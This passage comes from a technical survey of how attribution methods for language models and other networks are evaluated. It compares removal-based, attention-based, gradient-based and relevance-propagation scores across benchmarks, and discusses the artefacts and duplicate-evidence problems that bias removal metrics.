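Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend this account to eight widely used methods, showing that each fits a simple model g, usually linear, to the complicated model f near a given input. The methods differ in their neighbourhood (the distribution of modified inputs) and their loss (how they measure the error of the fit). LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion (another name for leave-one-out) switch features on and off and use squared error. The gradient methods vary the features continuously and compare the slopes of f and g. So gradient methods also have a target, but it is not the one a deletion test measures.

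Han and colleagues then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If an explanation has only a small error throughout one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d. Here d is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of the same type could achieve over all inputs. If f is linear, d is zero, and the theorem says only that the error is at least zero. For the museum model, d is positive because no linear model fits all eight versions.

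The proof constructs the second neighbourhood around an input where the explanation fails, so the theorem alone doesn't show that two tests people would actually use will disagree. To test that, the researchers trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion and two of the gradient methods did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best. The network is a small numerical model rather than a language model, but Ju and colleagues found the same pattern with text.

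Han and colleagues recommend checking whether a method exactly recovers the model when the model is itself simple. For continuous data, the check rules out some methods. It doesn't help choose between ablation-based methods for contexts, where a source is either present or absent, because LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion all pass it there.

The remaining option is to choose the neighbourhood according to how the scores will be used. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified, and that the setting has to supply the rest. Their example is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, stating the principal reasons. Official guidance describes acceptable ways to find these reasons, such as comparing the applicant with the average of those who scored at or just above the passing mark, which narrows the range of relevant comparisons. Context attribution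 has no such guidance, but its uses differ. Someone who wants to shorten a prompt needs to know what happens when many low-scoring sentences are removed at once. For someone who suspects a particular web page, removing that page alone is a better starting point. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and ask researchers to report theirs alongside the scores.

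### Optimising the metric on purpose

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, start from the same overlap as Ju and colleagues but draw almost the opposite conclusion. They say that an explanation e* solves a metric m for an input x if m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible explanation e. Occlusion solves two existing metrics, one that checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted category and one that correlates the scores with the effects of single removals. Zhou and Shah ask why someone who accepts such a metric as the measure of quality would use any method other than the one that solves it.

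One answer is that the metric may be bad. Zhou and Shah give the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where no single deletion changes the prediction. They therefore use two metrics based on removing more than one word. Comprehensiveness averages the fall in the prediction as words are removed, most important first. Sufficiency averages the remaining gap from the original prediction as words are added back to an empty input in the same order, so lower is better. Their algorithm searches for the ranking that maximizes comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, building it word by word and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each stage. On film-review sentences it reached a difference of 0.720. The best existing method, LIME, reached 0.649 and took slightly longer.

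The obvious worry is that a metric stops being a good measure once people optimise it (Goodhart's law). Zhou and Shah tested for this in several ways and found little sign of it. Their rankings came first on a metric they had not optimised, the fraction of words that must be removed before the prediction changes, with 25.2% against 28.1% for LIME. They did less well on the correlation with the effects of removing single words, at 0.438 against 0.527 for LIME and 1.0 for occlusion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) later directly optimised similar insertion and deletion curves for images, and scored the methods under two kinds of perturbation to see how much the results depended on that choice.

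These results make it reasonable to build a method by optimising a metric directly once there is a good argument for the metric, but that argument has to come from elsewhere. Yeh and colleagues point out that their sensitivity metric, which measures how much an explanation's scores change when the input changes slightly, gives its best possible result to an explanation that never changes and so carries no information. The reward in SelfCite has a similar flaw, since citing the entire context can maximise it.

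The ranking that scores best on one metric may not score best on another. In the museum example, with log-probabilities in place of probabilities, the order A, B, C has the best comprehensiveness, because removing A and B takes away the year. The order A, C, B has the best sufficiency, because once A has supplied the year, C adds more than B does. Zhou and Shah's rankings scored best on both measures on average, which suggests that such conflicts were mild in short film-review sentences.

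Zhou and Shah acknowledge the circularity problem. They note that any attribution method can become a metric if other methods are scored on how close their outputs are to its own. Using a method this way amounts to claiming that it is the best one, which they describe as seemingly "unjustifiable circular logic". They propose studying the properties of each concept separately from its role as method or metric, and judging explanations by whether they help people do something useful.

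Removal metrics are solvable because they use only the model's outputs, which an attribution method can also compute. Classifier accuracy is different, because researchers measure it by comparing predictions with labels that the classifier can't see.

For contrast, Zhou and Shah also tested rankings against text they knew the models relied on. They gave film reviews random labels, inserted text that matched the labels, and trained models that had to use the inserted text to predict well. When they inserted sentences into only one category of review, their optimised rankings were the most accurate, with 92% of the top-ranked words coming from the insertions. When they inserted sentences into both categories, the figure was 67%, below LIME and occlusion (both 72%) and the plain gradient (70%). The plain gradient had come last of the existing methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their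 explanation is that deleting words from a review of one category doesn't turn it into a review of the other, so the search never makes the comparison that would reveal the inserted text.

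## How attention and gradient methods are scored

Attention and gradient methods compute their scores without removing anything, so a removal test can't favour them in the way the top-1 drop favours leave-one-out. But their scores don't estimate removal effects, so a poor result is hard to interpret. The method may have picked the wrong sources, or it may have measured something other than removal effects.

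### What the two kinds of score measure

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. Before the model writes a token, every head gives each earlier token a weight. Each head's weights are never negative and add up to 1. The head then uses them to take a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens and passes the result to the rest of the network.

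The attention score that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use as a baseline for ContextCite is

attention(s) = Σ ā(t, j), summed over every response token t and every token j of source s

Here ā(t, j) is the attention weight on context token j when the model generates response token t, averaged over all heads in all layers. Because the score is a sum over tokens, a long sentence tends to score higher than a short one.

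Gradient methods start from the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's first layer. The gradient gives, for each of these numbers, the rate at which the response's log-probability changes as the number changes. The score is

gradient(s) = Σ ‖∂ log p(R | C, Q) / ∂eⱼ‖₁, summed over every token j of source s

where eⱼ is the embedding of token j and ‖·‖₁, the L1 norm, adds up the absolute values of a list of numbers. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every token at once. The ContextCite experiments also tried the L2 norm, which squares the values, adds them and takes the root, and found it slightly less effective.

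### Why neither score is a removal effect

Suppose the museum context had a fourth sentence, "A plaque by the entrance gives the opening year as 1978." Removing it would probably make the response "The museum opened in 1987" more likely, so its leave-one-out score would be negative. Neither baseline can give it a negative score, since gradient norms and attention weights are never negative. Both might give it a high score, because the model has to take it into account. If a method ranked it first, the top-1 drop would be negative.

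The L1 norm of the gradient measures how much the log-probability could change under the worst small change to an embedding. If every number in the embedding may move up or down by at most a tiny amount ε, the log-probability can change by at most about ε times the norm. Deleting a sentence is not a small change of this kind. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding, number by number, and adding up the products keeps the sign and estimates how far the log-probability would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. This is closer to measuring removal, but it did worse than the norm in the ContextCite experiments.

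A gradient also describes only small changes. Let t be the strength of a source, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present), and suppose the probability of the response is 1 / (1 + e^(5 − 10t)). This is 99.3% with the source and 0.7% without it, so removing the source lowers the log-probability by 5.0. The slope of the log-probability at t = 1 is only 0.067, about 75 times smaller, because the model is nearly certain and would remain so if the source were slightly weaker. The slope is likely to be most misleading for the sources that make the model most certain of its response, so it could change the ranking of sources, whereas understating them all by the same factor would not.

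The same criticism appears in recent papers on other attribution methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that gradients can approximate causal effects unreliably, though they take little compute to calculate for many components at once. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires faithful scores to predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance, and holds that gradient methods fail because local sensitivity doesn't match the size of the intervention. Liaw and colleagues' Taylor expansion is one response to this problem, since it adds the higher-order terms that a plain gradient leaves out.

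Attention weights have a different weakness. They measure how much a head drew on each token, but not how the result affected the output. The token's vector may have been small, or later layers may have cancelled its effect. Information also moves between tokens, so a head that attends to the last word of a sentence may be picking up information that earlier layers stored there from the rest of the sentence. Attention rollout is meant to account for this movement by multiplying the attention weights of successive layers, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues found it less effective than plain averaging.

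In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe two further limits of attention weights. The weights don't capture interactions between tokens. They also help produce the probability distribution over the next token, not just the token the model writes. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 50% and "dog" 40%, it has probably attended to evidence for both, and its weights don't show which evidence supports which word.

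Setting attention weights to zero is closer to removing a source, but how close depends on which layers and heads are affected. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) attributes each step of a model's written reasoning to earlier steps, mainly by deleting steps and fitting a linear model. The paper also explores a version that needs less compute, which zeroes a step's attention weights in one layer and recomputes only a shallow part of the network after that layer. This only approximates deletion, because the step's contributions through earlier layers remain. AT2, the attention method that learns from ablations, trains on a more thorough ablation that masks a source in every layer and head.

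### Attention scores for the museum example

Suppose that averaging the attention weights and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives sentences A, B and C scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. We might expect these scores if the heads attend mostly to the year, which A and B state. The table compares them with the scores from the two ablation-based methods described earlier.

| | Attention | Leave-one-out | Linear fit |
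|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 drop | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Top-2 drop | 5.0 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| LDS | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Attention achieves a fifth of the maximum top-1 drop but the maximum top-2 drop, so how well it scores depends on the test. It ties on all three measures with the linear fit, which needed eight runs of the model, because both methods put the sentences in the same order and rank every pair above every individual sentence.

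A low top-1 drop isn't enough to show that attention weights are uninformative. In this example, the drop is small only because B repeats the year, not because attention missed the important source. The linear fit gets the same poor result, even though it uses measurements of every possible removal.

### The ContextCite benchmark

The main comparison of these methods on real contexts comes from the ContextCite paper. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini respond to examples from HotpotQA, CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise) and TyDi QA (questions about whole Wikipedia articles). They compared ContextCite with leave-one-out, average attention, the gradient norm and semantic similarity, which uses a separate embedding model to score a source by how closely its meaning resembles the statement's.

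ContextCite matched or beat every baseline on both the top-k drop and the LDS, even with only 32 ablations. Average attention was close behind on Llama-3-8B but far behind on Phi-3-mini, so the researchers concluded that attention is not consistently reliable for context attribution. Further experiments added a third model, Mistral-7B, and a dataset of questions typed into a search engine. ContextCite again outperformed attention, attention rollout and the gradient variants.

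ContextCite overlaps with the LDS in a way that attention and gradient methods don't, which may explain some of its lead. The overlap is a harder way to explain the difference between the two language models, because ContextCite has the same advantage on both. The relationship between attention weights and removal effects must differ between the models.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) found a similar dependence on the task. It compares its own method with several gradient and attention methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by masking the tokens that each ranks highest. On film reviews, where sentiment is spread over many tokens, all the competing methods degraded sharply and the new method kept a large lead. Masking a few words of a review leaves many others that carry the same sentiment. That could lower every method's score, but it doesn't explain why the new method's score fell less,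 so the other methods were probably also picking worse tokens.

### Learning a coefficient for each head

AT2 starts from the observation that heads do different jobs. In one example, a model reports the distances of a player's field goals in an American football match. One head attends mostly to the three distances in the match report, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging gives all of them equal influence. AT2 instead learns how much each head should count:

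AT2(s) = Σ θ(ℓ, h) · a(ℓ, h, s), summed over every layer ℓ and head h

Here a(ℓ, h, s) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to source s, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the response's tokens. The coefficient θ(ℓ, h) is the same for every context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients as follows:

1. Take 2,000 training examples, each with a response from the model.
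2. For each example, make 32 random ablations by tossing a coin for every token, and measure the probability of a sentence of the response under each. This takes 64,000 runs in total.
3. Start with equal coefficients, which reproduce average attention.
4. Adjust the coefficients to raise the correlation between the summed scores of the remaining tokens and the logit of the measured probability.

On Llama-3.1-8B, scoring a new response then took less than half the time of a single run of the model, even when AT2 had to recompute attention weights that the software hadn't stored. The formula allows negative coefficients, so AT2 can also give a source a negative score.

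Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with 400 examples from each of four datasets, using the top-5 drop and the LDS. AT2 consistently beat average attention and the gradient norm. It performed about as well as ContextCite with many ablations, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. AT2 performed similarly whether its training examples came from the same task or from a general collection of instructions. Coefficients learned on tokens also worked for whole sentences.

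The learned coefficients may help explain the earlier contrast between models. The large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers for Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly for Llama-3.1-8B. If the useful heads of Phi models sit mostly in a few layers, averaging over all layers would dilute their signal. This is a guess, since the ContextCite benchmark used earlier versions of both models.

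AT2's success has two possible explanations. The attention weights may already have contained the information, which averaging obscured, or AT2 may have closed the gap by training on the target that the test measures. Its training objective is almost the LDS, except that it uses ordinary correlation instead of rank correlation and logits instead of probabilities.

The first reading seems correct but incomplete. AT2 adjusts only one coefficient per head, yet it predicts the effects of removals in unseen contexts from datasets it did not train on. No choice of coefficients could achieve this if the attention weights carried no information about removal effects. Attention's poor results on the Phi models were therefore at least partly due to averaging across heads.

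The second reading matters most for comparisons between attention and gradient methods. AT2 learned from 64,000 measured ablations and the gradient norm from none, so AT2's lead doesn't show that attention is more informative than gradients. A trained combination of gradients might have improved just as much. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same training data and a similar number of coefficients. A model trained only on features unrelated to the language model's internals, such as a sentence's position and its word overlap with the response, would also be a useful baseline. If it came close to AT2, much of AT2's accuracy would come from general patterns in which sentences matter.

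Even with such controls, the result would still concern only the effects of removing sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues qualify their claim accordingly, saying that attention can faithfully attribute a model's behaviour at least with respect to the effects of ablating sources. They also tested whether AT2's scores are useful for another purpose, shortening contexts.

The same approach works with other kinds of input. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses each head's attention to a region of an image to predict the effect of blocking that region. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, this means 1,152 features per region. The training samples include only cases where the model answered correctly. That could be a drawback for tracing errors, because different heads might be useful when the model is wrong.

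### Agreement with human annotators

Attention and gradient methods can also be scored against human judgements rather than by removal tests. In *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) introduce MIRAGE, a two-step gradient method, and compare its citations with human judgements.

The first step finds the parts of the answer that depend on the context. For each token of the answer, MIRAGE uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's probability distribution differs with and without the context. It keeps only the tokens with a large difference. In the museum response, "1987" would probably pass this filter and "museum" would not, because the question already mentions a museum.

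The second step looks for the context tokens that led the model to write "1987". MIRAGE finds the token that the model would have written without the context, say "1990". It then computes the gradient of the difference in probability between "1987" and "1990" with respect to each context token's embedding, and uses the gradient's L2 norm as that token's score. It selects the three highest-scoring tokens, or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them.

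The first step of MIRAGE ablates the entire context, so the method is not purely gradient-based. The contrast in the second step narrows the attribution to why the model wrote one year rather than another. The norm still discards the sign, so a context token that pushes the model towards "1990" can score as highly as one that pushes it towards "1987".

The human judgements come from XOR-AttriQA, a dataset of factual questions in five languages. Annotators judged whether each retrieved document supported the answer. Qi and colleagues kept the examples where they could reproduce the original model's answer, which left 142 for calibration and 1,144 for testing. The baseline was a separate model with 11 billion parameters, trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

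| Method | Average agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Entailment model | 68.0% |
| Entailment model with machine translation | 84.2% |
| MIRAGE, threshold set without annotations, top 3 / top 5% | 79.0% / 83.4% |
| MIRAGE, threshold set on 142 annotated examples, top 3 / top 5% | 84.8% / 86.7% |

MIRAGE does well here for a method that needs no second model. But the annotators judged whether documents supported the answers, which is corroborative attribution, and the entailment model reached 84.2% without access to the model that wrote the answers. A method can therefore score well on this test without measuring what that model relied on. A faithful method could even lose points by giving a low score to a supporting document that the model didn't need.

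Qi and colleagues present the experiment as a measure of plausibility and say that they don't aim to show optimal faithfulness. They argue that MIRAGE is "intrinsically more faithful" than an external judge because it uses information from the model's own computation. The agreement figures don't test this argument, which rests on how the method works. Their ideal still relies on removing context, since they write that a maximally faithful approach would ablate every combination of context elements, which takes too much computation in practice.

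Calibrating the first step's threshold on annotated examples raised agreement by 5.8 points in one version and 3.3 in the other. AT2's test result also improved after a small amount of training on the kind of data its test uses, though its target was removal effects rather than human opinion.

### Agreement with other methods

Another way to judge attention is to compare it with gradients. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* describes a 2019 study in which Jain and Wallace found that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and other measures of importance. They also found that one could often change the weights without changing the output much.

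The low correlation is weak evidence against attention, since it would count equally against gradients if attention were the standard. The finding about changed weights is stronger, because it concerns the model's output and doesn't depend on any other method being right. Serrano and Smith tested attention more directly in the same year with a removal test inside the network, in which they set attention weights to zero and measured the effect. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the result shows that attention weights predict this effect but gradients predict it better. Gradients did better on this removal test even though the gradient method computes neither removals nor attention.

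### Completeness and other axioms

A third approach is to state mathematical properties that good scores should have. One such property, completeness, requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on a reference input, such as an empty context. In the museum example, the scores would have to add up to 6.0.

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness by construction. It addresses the problem of the flat slope by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the reference to the input:

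IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the reference, f is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input. In the one-source example, the slope is 0.067 at full strength, but its average over the path is exactly 5.0, which is the effect of removing the source. With several inputs, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) because the average slope along the path equals the total change in f.

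Sarpong and Commey describe a statement like "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" as a theorem about the method, which holds for any dataset or network. Completeness is therefore useful for classifying methods, but we learn nothing about a language model by checking it there, except perhaps whether the code works. The check also can't determine which reference to use, because two versions of Integrated Gradients with different references can produce different scores and each will pass with respect to its own reference.

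Completeness fixes the total of the scores but not how that total is divided among the sources. In the museum example, leave-one-out fails because its scores add up to 1.3, even though each one correctly measures the effect of a single removal. The attention scores add up to 1 and also fail, but multiplying them by six gives 2.7, 2.4 and 0.9, which pass. This rescaling leaves the ranking, both drops and the LDS unchanged. It does improve predictions of the size of effects, since infidelity, the squared-error measure of Yeh and colleagues, falls from 5.5 to 2.7 under random removals.

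The sensitivity axiom requires a nonzero score for any feature that changes the prediction, and a plain gradient can violate it where the output is flat. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that always give the same outputs. Attention weights can violate this axiom because two such networks can have different attention weights, while ablation scores always satisfy it because they depend only on outputs. Sarpong and Commey regard choosing a method as largely a matter of choosing which axioms to keep. That makes the dispute a modelling decision, which still has to be justified by what the scores are for.

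### Relevance propagation compared with gradients

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) builds a form of completeness into each layer. It starts with a quantity at the output and passes it back through the network, splitting it at each step among the units that contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 2.0 and got three quarters of its input from one earlier unit and a quarter from another, a simple rule would give them 1.5 and 0.5. Transformers contain operations that are harder to split this way, and variants of LRP handle them differently. Researchers can compute some variants with a modified form of gradient times input, so LRP is closely related to the gradient methods.

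Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use LRP to study mistakes on standard benchmarks. They take the first wrong token in a response and an alternative that would have put the model back on track, then attribute the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens. They chose a variant called AttnLRP because it had done better than other methods in tests of faithfulness, even though it relaxes the strict conservation of relevance between layers.

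They also ran their own comparison on 60 mistakes. For each one, they masked the highest-ranked input tokens and counted how many they had to mask before the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average tokens masked | Mistakes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, another variant | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The metric is again a removal test, but none of the three methods computes its scores by masking, so the comparison avoids the overlap that complicates ContextCite's lead over attention. It is fairly good evidence that removing the tokens LRP picks changes the outcome sooner than removing the tokens plain gradients pick. The gap between the two LRP variants is too small to mean much with 60 cases.

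The gradient baseline may score worse partly because it ignores sign. It appears to be a gradient norm, which can rank a token highly because the token made the mistake less likely, and masking such a token wouldn't help fix the mistake. LRP gives separate positive and negative scores. A signed gradient baseline would show how much of the difference comes from the sign alone.

Tan and colleagues also measured how concentrated the scores were. The ten highest-scoring content tokens accounted for 52% of the total for AttnLRP, 51% for CP-LRP and 44% for the gradient. Concentrated scores are easier to read, but they need not be accurate, since a method could get the highest possible concentration by putting all its weight on one random token.

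In one of their cases, a user asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in a Shakespearean style, without any commas, and the model writes a comma anyway. The gradient method puts most weight on words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while both LRP variants give more weight to "not allowed" and "commas". Tan and colleagues infer that the gradient is less faithful here. The LRP result is more plausible, since a person looking for the cause would start with the instruction about commas. But the model had just failed to follow that instruction, so we can't assume that it was the main influence on the comma.

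## Errors that method and metric share

Deleting a sentence removes its information, but it also gives the model an artificially altered text. If the alteration makes the response less likely, apart from the effect of the lost information, an ablation-based method counts that drop as part of the sentence's importance. A removal test that alters the text in the same way has the same error, so it confirms the score.

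### Information and artefact

For any set of sources S, we can write the measured fall in log-probability as

Δ(S) = I(S) + A(S)

I(S) is the fall that would have occurred if an otherwise ordinary context had lacked the information in S. A(S) is the artefact, meaning all other effects of the removal operation on the model. It can be negative, for instance if the model handles a shorter context better.

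Suppose that 0.9 of the 1.0 drop for sentence C in the museum example is an artefact, perhaps because deleting C leaves an unusual document of two sentences that repeat each other. Suppose also that deleting A or B causes no artefact.

| Source removed | Measured fall, Δ | Information, I | Artefact, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Leave-one-out ranks C first and gets a top-1 drop of 1.0. A method that ranked the sentences by information alone would put A first and get a drop of 0.2, so the test scores the worse ranking higher. We can't detect the mistake from these measurements, because the method and the metric both measure only the sum, and every score and drop would be the same if the whole 1.0 were information.

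Testing on fresh ablations doesn't expose the error either. If removing a given source always adds the same artefact, ContextCite's surrogate model learns a weight for that source that combines the effect of the lost information with the artefact. The surrogate then predicts new ablations as well as it would without the artefact, and its LDS could even be perfect.

An artefact of the same size for every source does less harm, because it raises every method's top-k drop by the same amount and so doesn't change how the methods compare. It does raise the LDS of any method whose scores are all positive and similar in size, because summing such scores amounts to counting the sources that remain. An artefact that differs between sources is more serious, because it gives ablation-based methods an advantage over attention and gradient methods, whose scores come from the intact text. AT2 probably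 has a smaller advantage, since it learns its coefficients from ablations and could learn to predict some of the artefact.

### Different ways of removing a source

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same deletion function to compute ContextCite's scores and to define both metrics. AT2's training ablations mask attention instead. The AT2 paper also uses a single Ablate function to train the method and to define its metrics, which suggests that its tests mask attention too.

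Masking a source in every layer and head blocks every route from that source to the rest of the text. If the masking works as intended, it differs from deletion mainly in the position numbers, where a masked source leaves a gap. Small implementation details can add other differences. For example, if the software sets attention weights to zero after they have been scaled to add up to 1, the remaining weights add up to less than 1, and each head passes on a weaker signal than it did in training.

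Whether a method removes tokens or whole sentences also matters. AT2 trains on contexts missing a random half of their tokens, which breaks up nearly every sentence, whereas ContextCite usually removes whole sentences. AT2's coefficients still worked for whole sentences, so artefacts of masking scattered tokens probably did not dominate what it learned.

Deletion can also break a link between sentences. In "The museum stands by the river. It opened in 1987", deleting the first sentence leaves "It" with nothing to refer to, which might make the response less likely even though the first sentence contains no information about the year. Replacing it with "The museum stands by the station" would keep the link, so the first sentence could look important under deletion and unimportant under replacement. Whether deletion has made an error depends on whether we count what "It" refers to as information,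 so the division between I and A is partly a matter of definition.

### Text unlike the training data

Models learn from mostly fluent text, so their behaviour on text with pieces missing may be a poor guide to how they use the full version. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods in Autoregressive Language Models*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) measured how often removal produces text that is out of distribution for the model. They altered the 10% to 50% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest in film-review sentences, and counted a result as out of distribution if it was more improbable under the model than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the percentage of altered sentences that were out of distribution for Gemma-2b-instruct, a small general-purpose model.

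| Alteration | Tokens chosen by gradient norm | Tokens chosen by erasure | Tokens chosen by Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the tokens | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Replace them with an "unknown" token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Replace them with a mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Set attention to them to zero | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |

The top row matters most for comparing methods. With the same model and deletion, the share of unnatural inputs ranges from a fifth to four fifths, depending on the method used to choose the tokens. So we can't assume that the artefact is the same for every method and cancels out.

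A copy of Gemma-2b fine-tuned to classify the reviews had rates of at most 2.3% throughout. The reviews had just as many words missing, so broken text is presumably less surprising to the fine-tuned model. Context attribution mostly deals with general-purpose models, for which the table is the better guide.

The figures probably overstate the problem for context attribution. Removing half the words from a one-sentence review does more damage than removing one sentence from an article, and removing whole passages may do even less. In the AT2 experiments on HotpotQA, models answered better when given only the two relevant passages than when given the full set, so deleting the others evidently did not hurt their performance. ContextCite's random ablations are more of a concern because they remove about half the sentences of a continuous article.

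One proposed remedy is to retrain the model on partly erased inputs so that they are no longer out of distribution. Retraining takes a lot of compute and changes the model, so the results may not apply to the original.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods in Natural Language Inference*, tried to show that unnatural inputs favour ablation-based methods. They used multilingual classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their alternative test gives the classifier an English input and its translation, without removing anything from either, and checks whether an attribution method scores matching words similarly. The table compares the results with those from comprehensiveness, one of the two removal metrics that Zhou and Shah optimised.

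| Method | Correlation across translations | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.315 |
| Layer activation, L2 norm | 0.70 | 0.311 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.23 | 0.291 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.290 |

The ablation-based methods in the bottom two rows do badly on translations but score close to the other methods on comprehensiveness. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that removal metrics unjustifiably favour ablation-based methods, because the metrics and the methods both rely on unnatural inputs.

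The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Layer activation comes close to the top of the translation test, even though it only measures how strongly neurons at one layer activate and doesn't depend on the prediction being explained. A method can evidently be consistent across languages without being faithful. The two columns also use different scales, so the narrow spread in the second doesn't show that the metric is biased or noisy. The ablation-based methods still come last on comprehensiveness in this table, so any bias in their favour was not enough to put them ahead.

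### Duplicate evidence

Duplicates such as sentences A and B cause an error even without an artefact. The small fall from removing one copy is correct, because the context has lost almost no information. The mistake is to conclude that the model didn't rely on that copy.

The size of the problem depends on the number of copies and the method. Suppose m sentences each state the same fact, removing all of them lowers the log-probability by 5.0, and removing fewer changes nothing. The linear fit below weights every possible ablation equally.

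| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out score of each | Linear-fit weight of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

In the linear fit, a copy's weight is the average difference it makes. A copy makes a difference only when all the other copies are absent, which happens in one in 2ᵐ⁻¹ ablations. Its weight is therefore 5.0 / 2ᵐ⁻¹, so averaging over random ablations solves the problem for two copies but not for ten. Shapley values divide the 5.0 equally among the copies, however many there are.

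The metrics have the same weakness. With ten copies, a method that correctly ranks all ten at the top gets a top-5 drop of zero, because five copies remain. A method gets a larger drop if it first ranks some incidental sentences that each affect only the wording. The ten copies also barely affect the LDS, because random ablations rarely remove all of them. The held-out check that Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend therefore has a good chance of catching two copies but will usually miss ten.

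An experimenter can also keep one source and remove all the others. In the museum example, adding a single sentence to an empty context raises the log-probability by 4.8 for A, 4.7 for B and 1.0 for C. A and B both state the year, and this test gives each copy full credit. But a one-sentence context is about as far from the original as a removal can go, so the artefact may be larger. The test can also miss sources that matter only in combination, such as the two passages that together answer a HotpotQA question.

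### AttributionLab: a network with known answers

To find out how far artefacts mislead a metric, we need a case where we already know which inputs matter. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built such a case for image classifiers by designing the images and setting the network's weights by hand. Designing the images alone would not have been enough, because in one test a trained network classified every training image correctly using only the objects at the edge, although the researchers had meant the objects in the centre to matter too.

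Each image in their main setup has patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network reports which patch colour covers the most pixels. It works in three stages:

1. A detector checks every pixel for each target colour. It compares the pixel's red, green and blue values with the target's, gives 1 for each match, adds up the three results and subtracts 2. Negative results become zero, so the output is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.
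2. A second component counts the detected pixels of each colour.
3. A final component passes on the counts, which the network converts into probabilities.

The background has no effect, and all patch pixels matter equally. Pixels of the target colour make that answer more likely, and pixels of a rival colour make it less likely. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters, comparable to a small conventional image classifier.

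The researchers could also switch what they call the Unseen Data Effect on or off. When it is on, extra channels respond to any colour that never appears in the designed images, and random connections feed the channels' output into the counting stage. If a test then recolours a pixel with an unfamiliar colour, the network's output changes unpredictably. This change plays the role of A(S).

Zhang and colleagues ranked a set of attribution methods by how well their scores matched the pixels that actually supported the answer. They then ranked the same methods with three perturbation metrics. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, much as the top-k drop removes sources, and Insertion adds them back. Sensitivity-N compares summed scores with the effects of altering groups of pixels, so it is the closest of the three to the LDS. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric's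 ranking and the true one.

| Metric | Without the Unseen Data Effect | With the Unseen Data Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three metrics agreed less with the true ranking when the effect was on, and Insertion hardly agreed with it at all. Even without the effect, when unfamiliar colours caused no artefact, Insertion and Deletion agreed only moderately with the true ranking, so unnatural inputs can't be the only problem. One possible reason is that the true ranking rewards finding all the relevant pixels, while a method could do well on a removal metric by finding just enough of them to change the answer.

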